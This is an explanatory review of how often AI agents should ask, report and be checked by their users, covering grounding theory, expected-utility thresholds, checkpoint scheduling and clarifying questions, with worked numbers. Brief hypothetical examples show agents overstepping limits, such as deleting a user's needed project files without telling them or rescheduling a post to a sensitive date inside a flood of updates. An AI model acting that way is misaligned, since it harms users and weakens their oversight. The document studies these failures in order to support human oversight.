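# How Much AI Agents Should Tell and Ask the People They Work For

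## What an agent and its user need to tell each other, and what it costs

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Its user has to tell it what to do, and it has to tell the user something about what it plans to do, is doing and has done. Both take the user's time. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that drafts emails. Its user often needs the same few kinds of follow-up message, such as replies to meeting requests and reminders, and has already specified their tone, length and recipients, but the assistant asks again every time. Each question is reasonable, since an email to the wrong person is worse than a moment's delay, but answering a day's worth of them can take longer than writing the emails would have.

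Bansal and his co-authors describe a better assistant, one that draws on earlier exchanges and asks only when a case is new or ambiguous. This is difficult because the agent has to recognise which cases are new. If it stops asking too soon, it sends the wrong email without warning.

The example comes from a list of twelve challenges. Five concern what the agent must tell the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused and whether it has reached the goal. Three concern what the user must tell the agent: the goal, any related preferences and what to do differently next time. The other four apply to all communication between them, and the email assistant illustrates one of these, choosing an appropriate level of detail. The list is based on its authors' experience of building agents and on earlier research. They did not measure how often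 each problem arises, and most of their examples are invented scenarios.

Bansal and colleagues ask three questions about level of detail: whether the user can give instructions without a long and unreliable process, whether the agent's explanations are clear enough to be useful, and whether the agent must confirm every request or can act alone in familiar situations. They say too much detail wears out the user, who has to write the instructions and review the output. It can also over-constrain the agent, so that it no longer explores alternatives or recovers from a failure.

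Another challenge on the list, helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, seems to call for more reporting rather than less. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent might break compatibility with older versions, leave the tests out of date, open a security hole or remove an unrelated function. The programmer can catch these faults only with enough information about what the agent did.

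Reporting more does not always help with verification, though. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent manages a user's social media accounts and sends an update about every draft, scheduling change and analytics trend. The user overlooks one update among dozens, which says that the agent has moved a post to the date of a sensitive industry event. The post appears and a backlash follows. Requests for approval carry a similar risk, called approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. But a rule of saying less would not have helped in another of the paper's examples, where an agent tidying a server deletes old files without telling the user, including project documents the user still needed.

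### Common ground

The paper's central term, common ground, comes from the psychology of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. Grounding is the process by which they add to it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask her anything until she showed that she had understood. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases, in which one person presents something and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding.

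People never understand each other perfectly, so they aim for a level of understanding "sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. This criterion is stricter when the stakes are higher. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, which people don't usually do in casual conversation. The email assistant needs a stricter criterion for the recipient's address than for the tone of the greeting.

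People also look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. Clark and Brennan name three common forms: an acknowledgement, continued attention, and a next turn that fits what came before. The fitting next turn matters most for agents because it needs no separate message. For example, a draft addressed to the right person in the right tone shows that the agent understood the request. This works for a draft because the user can still change it, but a sent email or a deleted file reveals a misunderstanding too late to prevent the mistake.

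Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" narrowly, to mean that an agent and its user agree on the goal, the state of the task and the likely outcomes. They do not suggest that agents understand as people do.

The classic answer to how much each side should say is the maxim of quantity, which the philosopher Paul Grice set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Under this maxim, a speaker should be as informative as the current purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. For example, if a mechanic repairing a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. Grice had doubts about the limit on extra information, since the excess might merely waste time. But he also argued that extra detail can raise side issues, and that hearers may assume it was included for a reason and try to work out what that reason is.

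Clark and Brennan object that this sort of advice assumes a speaker who can produce the right message at the first attempt. Real speakers are short of time, make mistakes and often don't know what the listener knows. Clark and Brennan prefer the principle in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) that partners try to keep their joint effort low, from the first attempt until they accept the result. Offering something rough and letting the other person help often takes less joint effort than composing something complete. On this view, a user who types a short, vague request has done nothing wrong, because one good question from the agent may take the pair less effort than a full brief would have.

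The principle needs some care when one partner is a machine. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, and the addressee bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven, which include delays, changes of speaker, faults and repairs. A person has to spend effort to talk at length, but a language model can produce a page of explanation in seconds, and reading that page takes as much effort as it always did. Nothing in the exchange itself then keeps the agent brief, so the designer has to account for the reader's effort.

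The burden of communication also varies with the medium. *MAESTRO* (2026) tested a conversational agent that gave more feedback than a baseline agent. Users reported a higher burden than with the baseline in voice mode, but a lower one in text mode. The paper's tentative explanation is that the agent's wordiness added to the delays of taking turns by voice. Unneeded detail is harder to skip in speech than in text, because the user has to listen to it or interrupt the agent.

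Both halves of Grice's maxim can be turned into numbers. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, gave agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated phone, together with a record of the user's past activity. Take "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The record shows which restaurant is meant, but only the user knows the time and the size of the party. Ning and her co-authors score an agent's questions in two ways:

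- recall is the number of necessary details the agent asked about, divided by the number of necessary details;
- precision is that same number of necessary details asked about, divided by all the requests for information the agent made.

An agent that asks about the restaurant, the time and the party size has full recall and a precision of two thirds. One that asks only about the time has perfect precision and a recall of one half.

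Seven recent models asked at most about 44% of the questions they needed to ask (recall), and 60% to 77% of their requests were necessary and not repeated (precision). The best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. Adding a compulsory round of clarification raised recall and success but lowered precision. The user was a language model with unlimited patience, so the scores count unnecessary questions but don't show how many a person would tolerate.

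The email assistant asks for what the user has already told it, which is partly a memory problem. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 99 sessions with each of four simulated users, whose reactions showed how they liked an assistant to behave. Agents without memory then picked the user's preferred way of working 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from random choice. A notes file that the agent reads in full raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that search stored memories for relevant passages gave no improvement.

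### Where the costs fall

"Too much communication" can refer to five different problems, and a change that reduces one often makes another worse. Four affect the user and together make up the user burden, the time and attention a person spends on working with an agent. The fifth is a limit on the agent's freedom to act.

| Cost | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Before the work, and again with each correction | Spelling out tone, length and recipients for a routine email |
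| Answering interruptions | Mostly during the work, sometimes just before it | A clarifying question about the request, or a confirmation request before a purchase |
| Reading reports | Mostly during the work | Dozens of updates about scheduled posts |
| Checking results | After the work | Going through a 100-page literature survey for invented references |
| Keeping to a plan that no longer fits (the agent's cost) | Fixed before the work, felt during it | The user has settled on a shop that turns out not to deliver until next month |

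The user, rather than the agent, suffers from a bad plan, through a late delivery or a poorer result. It still makes sense to separate this burden from the other four, because the user does not notice it while giving the instructions. A user who writes two pages of instructions will probably face fewer questions later, but the agent then has to work within decisions the user made before anyone had checked what the shops had in stock.

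An agent that never interrupts leaves the user to discover all its guesses at the end, when some can no longer be corrected and others are easy to miss. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors that mattered. Clark and Brennan note that one fault in a conversation tends to lead to others, which is why speakers correct themselves as soon as they can. Similarly, a wrong assumption in the second step of a long task can spoil every step that depends on it.

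An agent's question can take up more of the user's time than the answer itself, because the user may be busy with something else when it arrives and, like someone replying to an email, have to remember what it is about. Clark and Brennan observe that when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, people do more within each turn. An agent working in the background could do the same by collecting its questions and restating enough of the task for the user to answer them without searching back. Whether a question is worth asking is a matter of expected utility, and depends on how unsure the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do.

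### Measuring common ground with an AI partner

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle that earlier researchers used with pairs of people. A Helper sees a pattern made of four pieces. A Worker, who cannot see the pattern, has 24 pieces, many of them alike. The two exchange typed messages until they agree that the Worker has rebuilt the pattern. After a practice round, they solve four puzzles that use the same pieces in new arrangements, so a pair that has settled on names for the pieces should need fewer words each time.

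Forty people took part, each paired with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board after each move. The researchers counted exact solutions, words and messages, and checked whether both partners came to use the same expressions for the pieces. A second model labelled each message as presenting something, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting.

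Pairs with a shared view of the board solved clearly more puzzles. Accuracy did not improve over the four rounds, with or without the shared view. Human Helpers who could see the board used fewer words as they went on, as people do with each other, but the model kept describing pieces in full. It wrote "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would write "the checkerboard". Some people adopted the model's identifiers for the pieces, such as "ID16", and then had to remember them or ask for a list.

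Pairs of a person and a model without a shared view of the board used about as many words as pairs with one, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. In earlier studies, human pairs without a shared view talked more to make up for it. The model's responses in the message logs may explain the difference. When one participant asked "is that right?", the model replied that it could not see the board and moved on to its next instruction. Another participant told it to rotate a piece, and had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle.

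The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view. It included no human pairs, so the comparison with them relies on older experiments. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, and Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to it. The participants' behavior may generalize better than the model's. They asked for clarification at first but did so less over time, which the researchers suspect was because the model did not build on their questions. A designer who took this decline as a sign of growing agreement would have been mistaken.

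## Calculating when a check is worth the interruption

An agent with an action ready can take it, ask the user first, or do nothing. The usual way to choose between these comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that could open the calendar or fill in an appointment when a user opened an email. It was rarely clear from the message whether the user wanted this, so LookOut estimated the probability from the message's wording, after training on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

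### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Call the probability that the user wants the action g. There are four possible outcomes, since the program may act or not and the user may want the action or not. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and weights it by how likely it is:

Expected utility of acting = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

Expected utility of doing nothing = g × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(nothing, unwanted)

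Each of these is a straight line when plotted against g. The lines cross at a threshold probability, and the program should act only when g is above it.

Asking adds another line, which is usually flatter because a needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment window, and asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than simply doing it. The program then has two thresholds: it does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

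Suppose, for example, that the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the action. The program should do nothing when g, the probability that the user wants the action, is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If asking were worth less than 0.5, the program should never ask, because either acting or doing nothing would always have an expected worth of at least 0.5.

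The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program needs to be surer before acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Concentration also makes questions more disruptive. If it cuts the value of a needless question from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example, the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.75.

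To decide when LookOut should interrupt, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so he had LookOut adjust its wait to match. If the user ignored its question, the question disappeared after a time that depended on g. When the program could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An agent today can similarly leave an email as a draft. Horvitz describes this design but does not compare LookOut with a version that lacked the thresholds.

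Bansal and colleagues mention later work that applied expected utility to common ground by weighing an agent's uncertainty about the user's goal against the drawbacks and benefits of acting. One system used a smoothly changing colour to show how confident it was that it had understood the user. Looking at the colour takes less of the user's time than answering a question.

### A rule for a single action

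An agent with a task to do usually knows that the user wants something done, and the doubt is about whether a particular action is right. Four quantities then matter:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong;
- r is the chance that the user would notice this if asked;
- L is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, in minutes of the user's time;
- c is the cost of asking, also in minutes.

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and still misses a share 1 − r of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Asking is cheaper when

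p × r × L > c.

This is Horvitz's threshold between asking and acting, calculated with minutes instead of utilities. It assumes that the user never rejects a correct action and that a mistake takes no time to fix once the user has caught it.

Suppose a confirmation takes 15 seconds (c = 0.25) and a mistake takes half an hour to fix (L = 30). If the user catches every mistake, asking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.25 ÷ 30, or 0.83%, one wrong action in 120. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. At that rate, the threshold rises to 6.1%, or about one wrong action in 16.

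A higher threshold for asking does not make the action any safer. If an action has a 3% chance of being wrong, going ahead without asking loses 0.9 minutes on average. Asking a perfectly attentive user loses 0.25 minutes, but asking one who catches 13.6% of mistakes loses about 1.03 minutes on average, which is worse than not asking. The designer then has to make the question easier to judge, make the action easier to undo, or have something other than the user check it. Even an inattentive user is worth asking when the possible loss is large enough. If the mistake would waste 40 hours of work, the threshold at the 13.6% rate is below 0.08%.

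The 15 seconds don't include the time lost to the interruption itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of an interruption depended on when it came, and people needed time to recover from a badly timed one. If a question takes two minutes in all, the thresholds become 6.7% for the perfect user and 49% for the inattentive one.

The rule is a special case of a more general one. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent compares the expected utility of the best action it could take now with the expected utility of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers by their probability. The difference is the value of the question. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting c, and stops when no question has a positive net value. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question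 cannot have a positive value if its answer would not change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or would choose. Searching for the answer may be better than asking because, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) argues, it leaves the user's attention free for other tasks.

An agent that applies the general rule has to estimate the value of its own questions, and one test suggests that agents do this badly. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They scored the demand on users' attention from 0 to 100, counting each question and adding more for those that were hard to read or unnecessary. Agents that could ask freely scored 29.5. Agents that weighed a question's estimated value against its burden scored 30.7 and did slightly worse on the tasks. A plain limit of one to three questions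 lowered the score to 13.7. When the researchers applied the same limit to both methods, the agents that estimated value chose questions that a judge model rated as less useful.

The limit also reduced the improvement from asking questions to between 49% and 80% of what unlimited questions had brought. The result suggests a problem with the agents' estimates rather than with the calculation, so a designer who can measure p and L from records may do better than an agent that guesses them each time.

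### Checkpoints in a task with many steps

The rule handles one action at a time, so it doesn't account for mistakes that carry forward in a long task. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. The participants checked every step of their first task but only the end result of the other four.

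Most followed the same pattern. They checked whether the final screen looked right. If it did not, they went through the record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step, told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the work from that step on. Zhou and her co-authors call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, although one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job themselves. Participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, which were games, participants saw that the game had gone badly but could not find the mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

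Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it at step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + S(i, j) × B(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m) + B(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C(j) is the time the user needs to confirm the state at step j;
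- S(i, j) is the chance that every step since i is right, found by multiplying the steps' success rates;
- F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one;
- D(m) is the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m;
- K(m) is the time to tell the agent what to correct;
- R(m) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j;
- B(j) is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end, and B(m − 1) is the same from the last correct step.

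The part before the sum covers the confirmation and the case in which there are no errors. The sum covers every step where the first error might be. Because a redone step can go wrong again, the formula goes back to step m − 1 after a correction rather than moving on from j. It leaves out the time the agent takes to run each step for the first time, which is the same under every schedule. The user always checks the final step, so a program can start there and work backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

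The model assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong and that errors carry forward unless someone corrects them. It also assumes that the user does not know the task well and so has to review it from the start, and that once the user has approved a step, everything before it counts as correct.

### The experiment with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent with fixed speeds and error rates. Forty-eight people from a university supervised it on 8-step shopping tasks, 12-step image-editing tasks and 16-step *Overcooked* tasks. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The two versions had different content, but the error was in the same place.

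Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with intermediate checks and 264.7 seconds with a check at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end. Most did not think the intermediate checks had disrupted their work.

The experiment compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end, so it shows that some intermediate checks can help, but not that the model places them better than a simple habit such as checking every fourth step. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with random ones, in which each step had some fixed probability of becoming a checkpoint. Very few or very many checks made the task slow. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of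 checks. If that holds with real agents, the approximate number of checks matters more than their exact placement, at least when all the steps are about equally risky.

Every paired trial also contained an error, which favours intermediate checks. With the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error (for the shopping task, 0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34), and an intermediate check in such a run only adds time. In the runs with errors, intermediate checks saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

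The time saved was mostly waiting time. Across both conditions, the agent's work took up 78% of the average trial, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. The participants had to sit through the waiting, but someone who gives an agent a task and goes to a meeting may find three short interruptions worse than one longer wait.

### A worked illustration

A simpler version of the problem fits in one line of arithmetic. Imagine a task of 30 steps that take half a minute each. The user checks the work after every k steps, and each check takes one minute and catches every error. If anything in a block of k steps is wrong, the agent redoes the whole block until it is right. With an error rate of e per step, a block succeeds with probability (1 − e)^k, so the expected total time in minutes is

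(30 ÷ k) × (0.5k + 1) ÷ (1 − e)^k.

The numbers are invented, and the work would take 15 minutes with no errors and no checks.

| The user checks | Total time at 5% errors per step | Total time at 0.5% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 47.4 minutes | 45.2 minutes |
| After every 5 steps | 27.1 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 30.1 minutes | 18.9 minutes |
| Halfway and at the end | 36.7 minutes | 18.3 minutes |
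| Only at the end | 74.5 minutes | 18.6 minutes |

At a 5% error rate, an agent whose work is checked only at the end needs between four and five complete attempts on average. Checking every five steps takes about a third as long overall. At a 0.5% error rate, adding a check halfway saves about 16 seconds, which few people would think is worth an extra interruption.

The totals combine the user's time with the agent's. At 5%, the user spends about 7.8 minutes on checks when they come every five steps, and 4.7 when there is one check at the end. The agent works for the other 70 minutes of the end-only schedule. The schedule that finishes soonest is therefore not the one that takes the least of the user's attention, so a designer has to decide how much a minute of waiting should count compared with a minute of checking.

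Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same formula for automatic checks on a language model's work. When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is close to √(t/e), where t is the time a check takes, measured in steps, and e is the error rate. A one-minute check takes as long as two steps here, so the agent should be checked about every 6 steps at a 5% error rate and every 20 at 0.5%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs about a third as many checks.

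Zhao and colleagues also show that this depends on a check taking the same time however much work it covers. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, spacing checks out saves none, and the user might as well check every step. Real checks fall between these cases, because returning to the task takes the same time for any block of steps, but reading a longer block takes longer. In Zhou's experiment, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because participants had only the latest steps to consider. The illustration therefore understates the time needed for a single check at the end, though it also overstates the rework under that schedule by making the agent redo correct steps along with the wrong ones.

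### Error rates, old and new

Zhou and colleagues justify their error rates with benchmark success rates of around 30% on tasks with many steps, equivalent to about 90% accuracy on each of ten steps. These results come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and are too old to describe the agents people use now. This matters because the number of checkpoints in their calculations depends heavily on accuracy. For a 16-step image-editing task, they place a checkpoint at nearly every step when accuracy per step is 70% or less, but only a final check when it is 99%.

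Newer error rates vary a great deal with the task. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems, each depending on the answer before it. Working through each chain in one go, the model got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains, equivalent to an error rate of about 0.6% per problem. On arithmetic with very large numbers, it failed at 4.9% of steps. These rates are close to the two in the table and would lead a designer to very different schedules for checks. Neither comes from a task with a user present, such as shopping or office work.

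Better agents will not always need fewer checks, because people may give them longer tasks and the best spacing between checks does not depend on the length of the task. If a task had 300 steps instead of 30 and the error rate were 0.5%, a single check at the end would bring the expected time to more than 11 hours, while a check every 20 steps would keep it to about three.

### When the estimates are wrong

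Establishing that an error rate is low takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that p is below the 0.83% threshold, a designer would need to see about 360 similar actions without a single error. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark figure and updating it with each success or failure, so that checks are frequent at first and become rarer as the agent proves reliable. This works only if users notice the failures. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong and the user catches 13.6% of those errors, the recorded error rate will be about 0.7%. Because that is below the threshold, the schedule would reduce checks on an agent that still needs them.

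When the error rate is unknown, a schedule that does fairly well across the plausible range is safer than one that is best for a single guessed rate. In the table, checking every ten steps takes at most three minutes longer than the best listed schedule at either error rate. Checking only at the end is nearly the best at 0.5%, but takes 47 minutes longer than the best at 5%.

The formulas also treat errors as independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. They prove that if the chance of an error always lies between two values, whatever has happened before, the expected time lies between the formula's results for those values. With a check every ten steps, the expected time would be between 18.9 and 30.1 minutes, however the error rate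 varied between 0.5% and 5%.

That guarantee does not cover an agent that has misunderstood the task, because the agent may repeat the same mistake each time it redoes the block. Only a correction from the user will help, and it should come early. If a designer knows which steps are unreliable, the full model can use a separate success rate for each step. In a simulation with four unreliable steps in the middle of a task, the model placed more of the checks around those steps.

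Users may also miss errors, and the average completion time does not show this. If the user in the illustration catches only 90% of faulty blocks, with a 5% error rate and a check every five steps, the expected time falls slightly, from 27.1 to 26.4 minutes, because the agent redoes less work. But about 16% of finished tasks now contain an error the user approved. Nobody looks for that error again, because everything before an approved step is assumed to be correct.

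Both the checkpoint model and the illustration count only time, and both assume the agent can redo whatever went wrong. Participants in Zhou's experiment wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on trivial ones such as shopping, although shopping had the highest error rate per step of the three tasks. Their preference was reasonable, since a wrong item in a cart is easy to replace before payment. For a step the agent cannot undo, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file, the time needed to redo it is the wrong measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before such steps, however reliable the agent seems.

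## Asking about an unclear request

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still do the wrong thing when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. A clarifying question helps only if the user is the best source of the answer, so the agent has to work out what is unclear before it decides whether to ask.

### What is unclear, and who can settle it

Sometimes a request leaves out a fact the agent needs. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, an agent building a daily sales report does not know which time zone defines a business day. The agent may be able to find the answer in the project's tests or earlier discussions. If nobody wrote it down, only the user can provide it.

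A request can also contain a name or description that fits more than one thing. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to call Alex from work. The contact list has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so asking "which Alex?" would waste the user's time. The user also wants to text Maya about picking up party supplies on Saturday. The list has a home number and a work number for Maya, and it doesn't show which one the user means. An assistant that picks the default without asking sends the message to her work phone.

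Preferences are harder to look up. A request to "book a flight to London", the example in *Value of Information*, omits the budget, the departure time and how many layovers the user will accept. The agent can use past bookings to narrow down all three, but only the user can confirm them, because someone who has always taken the cheapest flight may want a direct one this time.

Finally, instructions can conflict. A user might ask for the cheapest flight and for a particular airline that turns out to be more expensive. The agent can discover the conflict by searching for fares, but it can't learn that way which instruction matters more to the user. Requests with a false premise are similar. An agent told to cancel a booking that does not exist can find this out for itself, but the user has to decide what to do instead. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask useful questions, includes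 separate tests for false premises and for missing information.

One short request can raise several of these problems. "Cancel my subscription", another of Suri's examples, may not specify which service the user means, whether to pause or end it, and from what date.

### What an answer is worth

Bansal and colleagues imagine a user who asks a research assistant for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors may share. The agent could ask which one the user means, or it could pick the one who works in the user's field or whom the user has cited before. The paper's example has no numbers, but some invented ones show when each choice is better.

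Suppose the agent's best guess has an 80% chance of being right, and a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time. Guessing then wastes 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average. An agent that knew the answer would waste none, so the value of perfect information is 2 minutes, and a question that takes the user half a minute is worth asking.

Now suppose the agent checks the user's own papers and finds that they repeatedly cite one of the Peter Clarks. If this makes its best guess 97% likely to be right, guessing wastes 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 minutes on average, which is less than the half minute it takes to ask. Asking saves time only when the best guess is less than 95% likely to be right.

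The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what a question is worth, because a real answer may leave some doubt. Suppose there are three candidates, with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. If the agent lists all three, the answer removes all doubt and the question is worth the full 2 minutes. If the agent asks only about the most likely one ("do you mean the computer scientist?"), a "no" leaves two possibilities. The agent would then choose the second candidate and be wrong 5% of the time overall, so this question is worth 1.5 minutes. The list is better unless it takes the user more than half a minute longer to read.

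A simpler method is to ask whatever would reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a small model to do this by rewarding questions whose answers make the user's real goal more probable. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that this method is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent ignores both the stakes of the task and the burden of asking. For example, an agent with no idea whether the user wants the papers as a table or a list has one bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.9 bits about the three Peter Clarks. But if changing the format takes ten seconds, guessing wastes only five seconds on average, so the agent should pick one without asking.

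*Value of Information* tested the full calculation with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents guessed animals, diagnosed diseases, predicted which flight a user would prefer and shopped based on requests with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The researchers tuned the alternatives, such as asking a fixed number of questions, for each condition, but the calculation still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

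The calculation did worse when each question carried a larger penalty. On the combined animal and disease task, Gemini scored 5.01 with the calculation when each question deducted 0.05 points, against 3.65 for the best alternative. When each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The agent still asked questions whose answers did not improve its choices enough to make up for the penalty. Inaccurate probabilities may be the reason, since both models judged their own chances less accurately for diseases than for animals.

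Suri and colleagues' method relies less on a model's own confidence estimates. Their agent lists the actions that could fit the request and treats every possible value of an unspecified detail as equally likely, so two possible phone numbers each get a probability of one half. It asks the question that would most improve its chance of choosing the right action, after subtracting a penalty for asking about the same detail again. The method's weakness is that context either settles a detail, when the model fills it in, or has no effect, so the agent can't represent an 80% guess about Peter Clark.

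The researchers tested Suri's agent with simulated users in five areas, including travel booking and document editing. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the agent got 59.7% of actions fully right on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competing method got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. When the request already contained everything necessary, the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, when it should ideally have asked none.

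### Searching first, and waiting for a busy person

These calculations compare asking with guessing, while *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, from October 2026, compares asking with searching existing records. In its model, several agents share one person's attention, and each needs one missing detail that may or may not be in the records. In each period, an agent can search once or do one unit of work that does not depend on the detail. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model penalizes every search, every notification to the person, the time the person spends answering and every period a task remains unfinished.

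Let p be the probability that the detail is in the records, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ [1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k].

Each failed search makes it more likely that the detail was never recorded. If there is a 60% chance that it was recorded (p = 0.6), and each search has a 50% chance of finding a recorded detail (s = 0.5), the first search has a 30% chance of success. If the earlier searches fail, the chance falls to 21% for the second and about 4% for the fifth.

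For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. At one, the agent stops searching and asks. The other applies once it has asked and the person is unavailable, and tells it when to stop searching and just wait. While the question is pending, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period ÷ chance the person is available) > cost of a search.

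The bracketed term is the penalty that a successful search would avoid. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an answer, 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available half the time. The bracketed term then equals 3, so the waiting agent should give up after five failed searches.

When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for notifying the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. If the penalty is 8, it should ask after three failed searches. At 60, it should ask only after six, which is later than a waiting agent would give up, because a successful search would still avoid the notification.

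An agent should sometimes ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has to calculate shipping costs, it can ask the manager now and do the calculation while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should check earlier orders before asking. In one numerical case, adding one unit of other work raised from 50% to 75% the chance that the person would have to answer. Allowing agents to withdraw questions had the same effect in that case and lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. Asking few questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent is using someone's attention well.

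When several agents are waiting for the same person, which question the person should answer first depends on all the tasks. In one example, task A is urgent and its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its missing detail probably isn't there. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C. No priority score calculated for each task separately can produce both orders.

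The paper's policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other because they need the same person. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, 18% lower than always asking, and 29% lower than searching once and then asking. Most of that reduction came from balancing searching against asking within each task, since a policy that did this but ignored the other tasks had a cost only about 1% higher. Coordinating across tasks helped more in larger sets, lowering the cost by 12% with 48 tasks.

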